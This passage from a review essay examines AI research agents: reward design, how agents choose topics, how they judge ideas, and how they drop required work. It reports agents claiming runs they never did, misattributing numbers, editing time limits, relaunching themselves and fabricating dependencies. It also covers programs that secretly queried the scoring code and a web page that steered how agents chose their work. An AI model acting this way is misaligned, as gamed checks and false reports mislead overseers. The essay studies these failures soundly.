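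Pu and colleagues then let a fixed share of the rejected programs through the gate, using ungrounded rewards for both roles. A 5 percent leak raised the gap between the solver's reward and its accuracy during training from 0.16 to 0.44, but barely changed accuracy on test problems of the same kind. Test accuracy was still 65.1 percent with a 20 percent leak, but only 0.4 percent with a 40 percent leak. They tested no leaks between 20 and 40 percent, so it is unclear where in that range the collapse begins.

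The problem was harder to see on a broader mix of tests, where the average score fell below its starting level only when the leak reached 70 percent. But a 40 percent leak was enough to remove nearly all the benefit of training. With that leak the average was 32.9 percent, slightly above the starting level, compared with 61.9 percent with no leak.

These thresholds are probably not precise. In another run, the researchers kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then allowed a 5 percent leak. Accuracy later dropped to 42 percent, although the same leak had been almost harmless when present from the start. Either the timing matters or results vary a lot between runs, so a designer can't safely assume that a 5 percent leak is acceptable.

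Pu and colleagues also describe a "Grounded Proposer Paradox" ("proposer" is their word for the conjecturer). With an ungrounded solver and no gate, training in Python collapsed faster if the conjecturer's reward used true answers. They suggest that such a conjecturer writes cleaner programs, on which the solver's answers converge sooner, even if those answers are wrong.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Elsewhere they argue that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous programs, which would imply the opposite. The paradox also concerns only the speed of the collapse, since both versions ended near zero in Python. In the tiny language, the version with the grounded conjecturer reached a higher final accuracy, 38 percent against 18 percent.

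Pu and colleagues conclude that data gating matters more for stability than reward design. Their evidence supports this for problems with ambiguous or missing answers. But a validity check would not have stopped the drift that Bailey and colleagues found, because a theorem with a proof in Lean is valid even if it contains many pointless alternatives. The strict gate also did not prevent progress from stalling late in training, when fewer than 1 percent of the conjecturer's proposals were both valid and of suitable difficulty.

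### A score for diversity

Chen and Li model theorems mathematically as points in a network and link two only if any solver of the kind under study would have a similar chance of proving each. The conjecturer moves from known theorems to linked ones, and the solver trains on those it can prove.

Their main result is that the number of theorems the solver can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds. It depends on five assumptions:

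- Training starts from a supply of theorems with known proofs.
- With enough examples, a solver learns to prove nearly all theorems of the kind it trained on with at least some fixed probability.
- That probability drops by at most half between a theorem and any theorem linked to it.
- The conjecturer can find all the theorems linked to a given one.
- The network is infinite, and every finite group of theorems has many links to theorems outside it, in proportion to all its links.

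The last assumption is the most demanding, since it rules out large areas of mathematics with few links to the rest. But even exponential growth could consist of ever more complicated arithmetic problems. Chen and Li therefore propose measuring how widely a set of training theorems spreads through the network. For this part they assume a finite network. They start from the training theorems and follow a small, fixed number of random links:

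diversity = 1 / Σ (q(x)² / π(x))

Here q(x) is the probability of ending at theorem x, π(x) is the share of time a very long random walk would spend there, and Σ is the sum over all theorems. Suppose there are 100 theorems, each with π(x) = 0.01. If the short walks end equally often at each of ten theorems and never at the others, the sum is 10 × 0.1²/0.01 = 10 and the diversity is 0.1. If they end equally often at all 100, the diversity is 1, its maximum.

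Chen and Li design a conjecturer that prefers links leading to different parts of the network. They prove that it spreads out faster than a random one in a special type of network made of tight clusters. They ran no experiments, and the theory leaves out some of what real conjecturers do, such as adapting to the current solver and combining two known theorems into a third.

The measure might help with conjectures that cluster on a few topics, as STP's did. It is less clear that the measure would discourage messy theorems, because the formula does not account for a theorem's usefulness. If the network contained a vast number of statements with unrelated alternatives, spreading out among them would also increase diversity. Chen and Li say only that they believe diversity is related to the problem of artificial complexity.

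### Can the conjecturer exploit the Guide?

OMNI used a language model to filter tasks, but no part of the system learned to produce tasks that would pass the filter. By contrast, Bailey and colleagues' conjecturer had an incentive to write theorems that the Guide would score highly, because its reward in each of about 200 rounds depended on that score.

The rubric could sometimes reward the conjecturer more for an irrelevant theorem than for a useful one. A clear theorem with no connection to the target gets 1 for relevance, as long as it isn't trivial, and so scores 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 out of 8. A theorem that may be useful but has a moderately complex conclusion and an unnecessary assumption scores only 3 + 0 + 0 = 3. A clear and relevant theorem of the same difficulty would score higher than either. The conjecturer might also learn to write theorems that a small model rates as relevant but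 that don't help with the proof.

Bailey and colleagues report no sign of either. The average Guide score stayed high throughout, but this is weak evidence because a conjecturer that had fooled the Guide would also get high scores. The solver also kept proving new targets, which is stronger evidence because Lean checks those proofs independently. In the rounds before the solver proved a target, it trained increasingly often on theorems written for that target. This would be expected if the theorems were helping, but it could also happen because the solver was improving at the whole topic.

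The measurements of length and alternatives can't settle the question, because the rubric penalizes exactly those features. Bailey and colleagues developed the rubric during a long trial run, reading the conjecturer's theorems for flaws and telling the Guide to mark down the ones they found. Lenat similarly weeded Eurisko's heuristics regularly, but Bailey and colleagues put their corrections into a fixed rubric before the main run. They showed that a rubric can keep known faults under control for 200 rounds, but they did not check whether the conjecturer had discovered new ones.

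Bailey and colleagues expect that a fixed Guide will not be enough for the hardest problems, because the most useful kind of practice will change as the solver improves. They suggest training the Guide to recognize theorems that quickly lead to a solved target. The Guide's score would then depend partly on results that Lean can check, although the Guide would still have to predict which new theorems would help. It would also learn mostly from targets the solver had already proved, so what it learns may not apply well to the ones that remain.

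## What do autonomous research agents choose to work on?

People give many research agents a problem, and the agents decide only how to work on it. Agents that choose their own projects tend to pick the same ones as each other, and the language models behind them are poor judges of research proposals. Neither fault is drift by itself, and most of the evidence so far comes from single choices, which can't show a lasting shift.

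### Agents with a set problem and agents without one

ScientistTwo, a research agent from Google, works on a problem that a person gives it (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, *ScientistTwo*, 2026). It lists the limitations of the best published method, writes ideas for overcoming them, and sorts the ideas by a novelty score. It tries the highest-scoring ideas first and drops any that don't beat the published method in experiments. It improved on 86 of the 107 papers the researchers gave it. A bad novelty score could waste computing time on odd ideas, but it can't lead the system to a different problem.

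Some agents can choose only certain kinds of problem. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an autonomous mode in which one agent searches catalogues of open problems, picks one and checks that it is still open. Another agent tries to build invalid solutions that the checking program would accept, which should expose some loopholes in advance. The default goal specifies a problem whose best known result is a number or object that a program can check exactly, so a system with that goal will not choose to look for a better definition or a clearer explanation, however valuable. The designers asked for problems of this kind, so this limit is not drift.

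Small changes to an agent's brief may greatly affect what it works on, even when it is free to choose its own problems. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, had a coding agent find its own research questions by connecting recent technologies with problems in other fields. The agent screened the candidate questions for known faults and got a critique from a different model. Over 13 development runs, Fujimura changed the one or two sentences that set the research area, and the topics of the candidate questions and finished papers shifted greatly. Other parts of the system may also have changed between runs, so the evidence that the wording caused the shifts is only suggestive. If it did, the person who wrote those sentences had more influence on the topics than the word "autonomous" implies.

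### How The AI Scientist selected its ideas

The first version of The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI and several universities, could choose from a wider range of problems than ScientistTwo, but the range was still restricted. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, gave the system a template, a small working program for one kind of machine-learning experiment, and it could investigate anything it could test by changing that program. One template trained diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise.

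A language model started from one or two simple examples, such as changing the learning rate, and proposed new ideas one at a time, with access to the archive of earlier ideas. Each proposal included an experiment plan and the model's own scores for the idea's interestingness, feasibility and novelty. The model revised each idea over several rounds, then searched a database of scientific papers and discarded the idea if it found something too similar.

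Most ideas passed the literature check. In the diffusion runs, four models produced 204 ideas (counting the examples) and judged 163 of them novel. Claude Sonnet 3.5 approved 49 of its 51 ideas, and Llama 3.1 approved 31 of 51. Each model checked its own ideas, so Claude's higher rate could mean that its ideas were more original or that it was less strict. The three scores apparently had no cut-off, so they filtered the ideas even less.

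Lu and colleagues closely examined one idea, which was to split a diffusion model into two branches, one for overall structure and one for local detail. Claude gave the idea 9 for interestingness and 8 for both feasibility and novelty. After the system ran the experiments and wrote the paper, an automated reviewer gave the paper 5 and recommended rejection. Papers accepted by the NeurIPS conference average about 6 on that scale. The researchers thought the direction was well motivated but that the paper might be wrong about why the method worked. They also noted that models overestimate how interesting, feasible or novel an idea is.

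Overestimation affects the choice between ideas only if the model overrates some kinds more than others, because those kinds would then fill the archive. The design allows this feedback loop, since the archive can include review scores that influence later proposals. But Lu and colleagues generated the ideas without waiting for the reviews, to run more experiments in parallel. They saw no drop in average review scores but did not test whether the full loop would drift.

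The ten papers chosen for display show some repetition. Two of the four on diffusion models divide the network into two parts, and two of the other six are about learning rates, which was one of the example topics. This looks more like a tendency of the model or an effect of the examples than drift, because it could have happened without being rewarded by any score.

*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) dropped the templates. The model now starts from a description of a research area and writes something more like a grant proposal, before any experimental code exists. Its instructions are to be "very creative", to explain how the proposal differs from existing work, to stay within an academic laboratory's budget, and to write proposals that should lead to papers publishable at top machine-learning conferences.

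Removing the templates widened the choice of topic, but it also removed the guarantee that the system could run at least a basic version of the experiment. The new target, conference acceptance, is only a proxy for value, because conferences accept many papers that nobody builds on and sometimes reject good ones. Fujimura points out that people still did part of the selection in demonstrations of such systems, choosing the research area and which outputs to show.

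### A reward for changing the model's mind

AutoDiscovery uses a measure of surprise instead of judging for itself what is interesting. In *AUTODISCOVERY*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) give the system a dataset but no research question. The system proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs code to test it, then decides which result to follow up.

To measure the model's belief in a hypothesis, the system asks it n times whether the hypothesis is true, first without the experimental results and then with them. If the model answers "true" k₁ times before and k₂ times after, its average belief is:

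belief before = (1 + k₁) / (2 + n)

belief after = (1 + k₁ + k₂) / (2 + 2n)

The second formula includes the first set of answers, so the old opinion counts as much as the new evidence. Each average is the mean of a probability distribution, and Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how far one differs from the other. The search uses a simpler reward, which is 1 if the average belief crosses one half, or moves to or from exactly one half, and 0 otherwise.

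Suppose the data covers school districts and the hypothesis is that districts with more computers per pupil have higher test scores. The table shows four possible outcomes, each with ten answers.

| "True" before | "True" after | Belief before | Belief after | Bayesian surprise | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 2.4 | 1 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1 |
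| 10 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 4.7 | 0 |

The first two rows work as intended: the model is rewarded when its expectation fails and not when it is confirmed. The last two are odd, because a model that was nearly undecided gets the full reward for a small change, while one that was certain and then almost completely reversed its answers gets none. Yet the second model's Bayesian surprise is the largest in the table. The reward therefore favours hypotheses the model was unsure about over those that contradict its firmest beliefs.

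Rewarding surprise can also reward pure noise. Suppose a test is so inconclusive that the model is equally likely to answer "true" or "false" both before and after seeing the result. With ten answers before and ten after, the hypothesis would still count as surprising about 39 percent of the time. With a very large number of answers, the figure falls to 25 percent but no further. This resembles the television problem in curiosity-driven agents, though it affects only hypotheses on which the model stays evenly split.

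The system arranges its hypotheses in a tree, in which each new hypothesis builds on the results above it in the same branch. To decide where to continue, it gives each branch a score:

score = surprises in the branch / visits to the branch + C × √(2 ln(visits to its parent) / visits to the branch)

The constant C sets how strongly the search favours less-visited branches. Suppose C is 1 and the parent has had 100 visits. A branch with eight surprises in 20 visits scores 0.40 + 0.68 = 1.08, and one with a single surprise in five visits scores 0.20 + 1.36 = 1.56. The search goes to the second branch because that branch has had fewer visits. This makes it harder for the system to get stuck on one lucky result.

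Agarwal and colleagues tested 500 hypotheses on each of 21 datasets, using GPT-4o as the model. AutoDiscovery found 5 to 29 percent more surprises than other search methods using the same reward. The researchers also compared this reward with three alternatives based on GPT-4o's direct judgment of whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. People with advanced degrees in science or engineering then rated the hypotheses each search had found on four of the datasets.

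| Reward used in the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model says it is surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model says it is interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model says it is useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Bayesian surprise was far better at finding what surprised people. The 0.67 figure is slightly higher than the figure for any of the three groups of ratings (low, medium and high familiarity with the subject), so it can't be a simple average of them. But Bayesian surprise's lead is too large for the discrepancy to matter. Asking the model directly whether something is surprising hardly worked.

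The other two columns are less encouraging. People found about three quarters of the hypotheses interesting whichever reward had guided the search. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that "interesting" and "useful" are too vague to guide a search, which is an argument against judges like the one in *OMNI*. Alternatively, the raters may have been willing to call most competent hypotheses interesting. Either way, the experiment gives evidence that searching for surprise produces more surprising findings, but no evidence that it produces more valuable ones.

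### When the surprise is a mistake

A faulty analysis can move a model away from a correct belief. Suppose the school data uses 999 when a school's number of computers is missing, and the code treats this as a real count. The expected link with test scores may vanish, the model's belief shifts, and the system receives its reward. Later hypotheses in the same branch will probably use the same column, so they may repeat the mistake and bring more reward, which would keep the search working on the effects of a data-entry code.

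Agarwal and colleagues checked how often the analyses were faulty. Two people examined 175 hypotheses from one data set on body-mass index. They judged that 98.6 percent of the experiments were valid tests and that the code carried out 98.0 percent of them faithfully. This is good evidence that coding errors were rare on that data set, though the other 20 data sets may have been messier.

Searching for surprising results also concentrates any errors among them. Suppose that half of the faulty analyses are scored as surprising but only a fifth of the sound ones are. If 2 percent of all analyses are faulty, about 5 percent of the surprising results are mistakes, and if 20 percent are faulty, about 38 percent are. The two annotators appear to have sampled from the whole tree, so the error rate among the surprising results could be higher than the one they reported.

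Correct code can still lead to a wrong conclusion. In most of the surprises, the model first rated a hypothesis as likely and later rated it as unlikely. In some of these cases, the expected effect was probably absent, but a small or noisy data set can also fail to show an effect that exists. Expert ratings can't separate the two cases, because a false result may surprise an expert as much as a true one. Repeating the most surprising analyses on new data would be a better test.

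This could clearly lead to score mismatch, but the published results do not show that it did in AutoDiscovery. The rate at which the system found surprises barely fell over 500 hypotheses, which could mean either that it kept making real discoveries or that it kept finding errors that it scored as surprising.

### Many agents, few projects

A sensible choice of project can still be a poor one if a hundred other agents make it too. Averroes Labs asked 120 agents to choose their own projects in AI safety. Fantl (2026), in *Dear autonomous researcher*, reports that their choices overlapped about as much as if they had been spread evenly across 60 projects. With a weighted random draw, the overlap matched an even spread across about 890 projects.

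The second figure can exceed the number of agents if it measures the chance that two agents make the same choice. The 7,140 possible pairs among 120 agents would then include about 119 matching pairs in the first case and about eight in the second.

To make the draw, an agent divides its field into five to ten options, lists a few example projects under each, and weights each option by how promising its examples are. It then picks an option with a random number generator, because language models are bad at choosing randomly. It repeats this within the chosen option until it reaches a single question that it could start testing. A few rounds can spread agents widely. With seven equally weighted options in each round, three rounds lead to 343 possible projects and four rounds to 2,401.

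The randomness seems to have spread the agents out. Agents that listed their options and then picked their favourite were not clearly more spread out than agents with no help. This suggests that agents can think of different projects but agree on which one is best. They probably agree because of shared training, since many of them are copies of the same model and the rest learned from similar text. Fantl says that people spread out far more than agents do.

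Crowding is therefore a shared habit rather than drift, since it can happen without any agent's effort shifting over time. The agents may even be right that their favourite is the best single project. A drawback of the draw is that it sometimes assigns an agent a project it considers worse, and Averroes Labs could not measure how much this matters. The protocol makes most sense in a large field where duplicated work is likely, and less sense if one project is much more important than the rest.

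Fantl also wrote a letter recommending the protocol and placed a link to it in the search results of about 5,300 agents. Changing only the letter's title raised the share of GPT-6 Astra agents that used the protocol from 4 of 20 to 15 of 16. When the advice was phrased as an order, agents skipped it. Researchers could use this to spread agents across topics, but a stranger's web page can also alter how an agent chooses its work. An agent's topic might then depend more on what it happened to read than on any stable standard of importance.

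A related problem occurs within a single run, where an agent can keep trying solutions similar to its earlier ones. Papailiopoulos (2026) found this in *Fork-and-Flush*, where repeated runs of the same agent on the same task often settled at quite different scores, and the gaps remained after much more computing. The remedy was to periodically split the agent into several copies, each with the same files but a new conversation, and continue with whichever copy did best. Across 13 long tasks, this raised the average score by 66 percent compared with a single run and by 44 percent compared with the best of several separate runs, with the same amount of computing.

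*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) similarly says that fully autonomous agents have a limited "ideation radius" and tend to make small, short-sighted improvements. Both sources concern agents working on set tasks, so neither shows what happens when an agent picks its own topic. A fresh conversation helped the model find better solutions, so they were still within its reach even though it seemed to have run out of ideas.

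### Are model-written ideas original?

Studies of older models found the same lack of variety in ideas on set topics. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 short ideas on each topic, and only about 200 per topic were not duplicates. Yet in a blind review, experts in natural language processing rated the best of the model's ideas as more novel than ideas from other experts.

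That advantage disappeared when researchers carried out the ideas. In a 2025 follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si and colleagues randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent over 100 hours carrying one out. Reviewers then rated the finished projects. Scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ones, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. Rating only the proposals had therefore overestimated the model's ideas relative to the human ones. A research agent that ranks ideas before testing them relies on the same kind of rating.

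Some of the ideas that seemed novel may also have been copied from existing work without anyone recognizing it. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 model-written research documents. The experts judged that 24 percent either paraphrased the methods of existing work or borrowed substantially from it. A literature search like The AI Scientist's could miss such cases if the model described the old method in new words.

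These results concern weak judgement and habits from training. The models wrote their ideas in a single session and had no score to pursue over time, so the studies don't show drift. The models also date from around 2024, and current models may do better.

Evidence from November 2026 suggests that the difficulty persists. In a twelve-week experiment, 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared a server for their papers, reviewed one another's work and founded their own journal. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that the agents checked results reliably when they ran the code but produced few new ideas. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the research was rigorous but that the agents still needed human guidance. People set the laboratories' topics, so the experiment shows how original the agents were within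 a topic, not how they would choose one. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, which may have made their ideas more alike.

### Judging proposals

Poor ideas would do less harm if models could reject them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two AI safety proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five and about which the researchers felt confident.

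The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. Even that score may be partly luck. Baig and colleagues tested about 20 models and report that almost all were within two standard deviations of chance. With 92 pairs, the standard deviation from guessing is about 5.2 points, so the best of 20 independent guessers would score nearly 60 percent on average.

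Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions, scoring 69 percent, a result unlikely to come from guessing. Comparing proposals that answer different questions is also closer to what an agent does when it chooses a topic. The researchers found some evidence that, when two proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it.

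General ability does not seem to give a model this kind of judgement. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were among the leading models on general tests of agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both performed near chance on TASTE.

TASTE is an imperfect measure of judgement. Agreement among the researchers was only 53 percent before discussion and filtering, so the final pairs come from the small part of the field where experts agree. The experts could also be wrong, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. A reader commenting on *TASTE* estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable had done little reasoning and could not search the web. Both the people and Fable might judge better with more effort. For now, TASTE is good evidence that models don't reliably share experts' quick preferences, but weaker evidence that they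 choose bad projects.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on its own work. The tasks include planning research projects, and staff hold models to the same standard as human colleagues (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). For the November round, Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met that standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

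The agents' reuse of ideas fits the other evidence of shared habits, but their preference for their own work is a failure of judgement and is more likely to lead to drift. If a model rates its own ideas too highly and then builds on the ones it rated best, as The AI Scientist's archive allows, its mistakes can accumulate as inherited errors do in any other discovery system. Epoch's tasks were separate, so they show the bias but not its effect over a hundred rounds.

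## Do research agents replace the problem they set out to solve with an easier one?

An agent that chooses a good project may still not carry it out. Any long project requires the agent to set subgoals, such as which experiments to run and when to stop, and at each one it can choose to do something easier. In about a third of the runs examined in one 2026 audit, agents replaced required work with less demanding work. Agents also often reported work they had not done, though the evidence on why is weak.

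An agent that openly narrows its question has not committed problem substitution, because it does not claim to have answered the original one.

### Fifteen directions from working scientists

For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists for unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. Nearly all the scientists had present or past links to US national laboratories. They gave 15 research directions in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. One was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. About half were exploratory like this one, and for these the agent had to work out which experiment would answer the question.

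The scientists also described what a successful paper would need. Claude Opus 5 turned their answers into task descriptions and grading rubrics, and the scientists made 112 corrections. Each agent received the conditions in full, along with the original paper, its code and its data. The intent was therefore written down before the run, and the agent had read it.

Nine agents each wrote a paper on every direction, 135 papers in all. They had no time limit, and the researchers restarted an agent up to five times unless it judged its own work complete. GPT-6 Astra then graded each paper four times, with access to the code and logs, on three conditions:

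- Integrity: the paper accurately describes what the agent did. For example, every number has to trace back to a log.
- Completeness: the agent has supplied all the required files and records.
- Sufficiency: the results meet the scientist's own standard for success.

No paper met all three conditions. Only one was complete, and 114 failed the integrity check. The most common failures were a mismatch between the paper and the code (90 papers), numbers that contradicted the records (85) and claims of work the agent had not done (68). Many papers had more than one of these faults. The papers that passed came from only three agents, GPT-6 Astra (11), GPT-5.6-Sol (six) and Claude Opus 5.5 (four).

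A paper had to pass every item in a rubric, which may seem harsh. If papers could fail up to a tenth of the items, 31 would pass on integrity instead of 21, and 12 would meet the scientist's standard instead of none. Six of the nine agents would still have no paper that passes on integrity. The strict rule helps explain why no paper met the scientist's standard, but not why most papers failed.

### How the work got smaller

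Lee and colleagues read the full records of 64 runs to see what had gone wrong. In 58 of them, the agent treated a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement. In 34, it noticed an unmet requirement but recorded the shortfall or settled for a worse solution instead of trying to fix it. In 21, it replaced required work with fewer experiments, an easier comparison or a narrower goal, without permission. Those 21 runs are the closest to problem substitution, although some of the agents disclosed the change.

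One project required Claude Opus 4.8 to run a quantum simulation method on four test problems, each with two hardware layouts. It skipped two of the most compute-intensive runs and filled in their results by arguing that they had to match results it already had. In its final check, it listed all eight combinations but looked for only the four on the second layout, then recorded a pass for all eight. It didn't hide the shortcut, which it explained in its log, but anyone who read only the summary would think it had done the runs.

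In another, almost harmless case, the task called for ten runs of each method with different random numbers. One method involved no randomness, so the agent ran it only once. Nine more runs would have given the same result, but the agent later wrote, falsely, that every method had ten runs.

An agent can also drop part of a problem by accident. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch program included them at only one. The agent based its completion check on the launch program's list of runs instead of the plan, so the check reported that 41 of 41 runs had finished, although four planned runs had never started.

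In a plasma physics project, the agent changed its test after seeing the result. It had scaled down its simulations to save computing, and had declared in advance how closely they should match the published ones. They missed that standard at two of four points. The agent then wrote that the test rested on a false assumption and proposed a different test, which three of the four points passed. The paper reported the original failure, so the change of goal was open. The change may have been sensible, but the agent had a clear incentive to find fault with the first test because its simulations had just failed it.

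People can sometimes stop a substitution while it is happening. *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (2026), a case study of agents in chip design, describes a project on placement, the arrangement of components on a chip. The people in charge rejected restrictions that would have made a theorem easy to prove but abandoned the intended problem. They also had to stop agents from replacing research with audits and paperwork. An audit is easier to finish than a new algorithm, and it looks responsible. In a related project on logic design, four of the 16 interventions selected for study cut back reviews or procedures.

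### Are the false numbers invented?

The integrity check covers everything from invented experiments to careless descriptions. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed all the published grades and found that most failures were mismatches between what the paper described and what the agent did. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten repeats when the agent had run nine. The rubric items on whether the paper matched the code failed 52 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for the items on results typed directly into the code.

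Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced individual numbers from 18 papers by hand. Of 53 numbers without proper support, 47 appeared somewhere in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and the other six had no source. The researchers conclude that misattribution is a major failure mode.

Of the 53 numbers, 47 (89 percent) matched something in the agent's files, but this may not show that they were misattributed rather than invented. When the researchers altered the last digits of reported numbers to make them wrong, 88 percent of the altered numbers still had a match, so even an invented number would usually match something. Some of the matches do look like real misattributions, such as a rival method's accuracy credited to the agent's own method. Others look like coincidences. For example, one paper reported that a quantum circuit needed 1.57 times as many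 operations, and the only matching entry was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds.

The number of failures also depends on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. On integrity, it passed seven of the 24 that GPT-6 Astra had failed and failed one of the six that Astra had passed. At those rates, about 84 of all 135 papers would fail instead of 114. This estimate is rough because the sample was small and not fully random, but most papers would still fail.

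Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first on integrity, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply favoured its own company's models. Lee and colleagues also compared Astra's grades with the scientists' opinions, and the two agreed on whether papers had met their direction. But that comparison mainly tested whether Astra caught faults the scientists had noticed, so it is weaker evidence on whether Astra was too harsh about integrity.

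### ResearchArena

In *Into the Unknown*, a person set the problem. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a setup called ResearchArena, which gave agents only a field, such as computer vision or operating systems. The agent chose an idea, wrote a plan of experiments, ran them and wrote the paper. The plan records what the agent intended, so a reader can compare it with what the agent did.

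Three agents each wrote three papers in each of 13 fields, for a total of 117. They were Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, Codex running GPT-5.4 and Kimi Code running Kimi K2.5. An automated reviewer from Stanford scored each paper from the text alone, on a ten-point scale. The three agents then also reviewed every paper, with access to the code and results. Finally, the researchers inspected the papers and files themselves and identified three failure modes:

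- Fabricated results: the paper does not match the files, or its references are false.
- Underpowered experiments: the evidence is too thin, for instance one small dataset or a single run.
- Plan/execution mismatch: the agent left out something it had planned, such as a comparison with an existing method.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the paper alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
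| Score with access to the files | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Paper does not match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| False references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Plan/execution mismatch | 18% | 21% | 33% |
| Experiments planned per paper | 10.6 | 5.7 | 13.2 |

When reviewers saw only the text, Claude Code's papers scored about the same as the average human submission to the ICLR conference in 2025 (5.42). Scores fell for every agent once the reviewers could see the files, and Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

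The reviewers who saw the files were different from those who read only the text, and may have given lower scores simply because they were stricter. But uniformly stricter reviewing would not change which papers scored higher, and the order did change. Kimi Code's papers in fields that need graphics processors scored 0.20 higher than its other papers when reviewed from the text alone, but 0.50 lower when reviewed with the files. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents can write more polished papers in these popular fields, but that the experiments are harder to run correctly.

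The Stanford reviewer also judged human-written papers poorly. It scored accepted papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones, while human reviewers had scored them 1.52 points higher. An agent that learned to maximize the Stanford reviewer's score would gain little by doing better experiments.

Kimi Code planned the most experiments, but it also left out planned work and misreported its results most often. Codex planned the fewest and often described its papers as pilot studies. Its evidence was often thin, but readers could see that it was. Both agents did less than a strong paper needs, but what Kimi Code did is much closer to replacing the problem with an easier one.

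### Subgoals aimed at the evaluator

The agents described so far cut their own work or misdescribed it, but others have interfered with the system that limits or scores them. An early example is The AI Scientist, which rated its own ideas before testing them. Lu and colleagues reported in 2024 that when its experiments exceeded their time limit, it sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In one run, it also wrote code that relaunched itself, adding processes until a person stepped in.

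The agent could do this because it had permission to change the code that set the limit. Dharna and colleagues include the edits in their collection of unexpected AI behaviour and quote the developers' description of them as "sneaky". A simpler reading is that the model had learned from code written by programmers, who often respond to a timeout by raising the limit. Unlike H59's false claims of credit, the edits were not score tampering, because the time limit was not part of any score. The developers did not report how often the agent made such edits.

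A clearer case of exploiting a score comes from Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite a program for moving data between cloud providers as cheaply as possible. The task, called CloudCast, scored each program as follows:

score = 1 / (1 + cost in dollars)

Some programs searched for the scoring code while it was running them, then tried to use it to test many possible answers privately and submit the best. The best genuine programs scored about 0.01, which corresponds to a cost of $99. Programs that used the scoring code this way typically scored above 0.015, which corresponds to a cost of less than about $66.

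This is loophole finding, because the programs left the scoring code unchanged but used it in a way the designers had not intended. Sakarvadia and colleagues found the problem by reading the programs and then discarded everything that scored above 0.015. Choosing that cut-off requires already knowing roughly how good a legitimate answer can be. It would miss an exploit that gained only a little and discard a real breakthrough that scored above it.

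OpenAI also disclosed cases in 2026 in which its agents had exceeded their instructions.

### Pursuit of the score, inability or imitation?

The CloudCast programs were clearly built to raise a score. It is harder to explain why an agent would claim ten runs after doing nine. The agent might be trying to satisfy an evaluator, unable to do the full task, or writing what papers of this kind usually contain.

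Some agents did have an evaluator in mind. In one run that Lee and colleagues audited, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote that it had verified completeness "at every level a judge could check", although its checks mostly covered things like missing figures and broken cross-references. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 study, InnovationEval, in which agents ran many nearly identical experiments and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents disclosed this barely or not at all, though their transcripts showed that they were aware of it.

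However, an agent given grading conditions can reasonably expect a judge, and expecting one does not show an intention to deceive. The conditions also required every number to match a log, so reporting a false number was a poor way to get a good grade. An agent trying to cheat could have typed favourable results directly into its code, but the judge found this in only two of the 135 papers.

There is strong evidence that being unable to solve a problem leads agents to replace it with an easier one. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) tested an agent that sets up software so that its tests can run. In two of the three projects, a correct setup was impossible. The agent created fake versions of the missing components in all 48 attempts at those projects, and in none of the 24 attempts at the third. Half of the instructions asked only for a report on whether the tests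 passed, so "no" would have been an acceptable answer, but the agent fabricated components just as often under those instructions.

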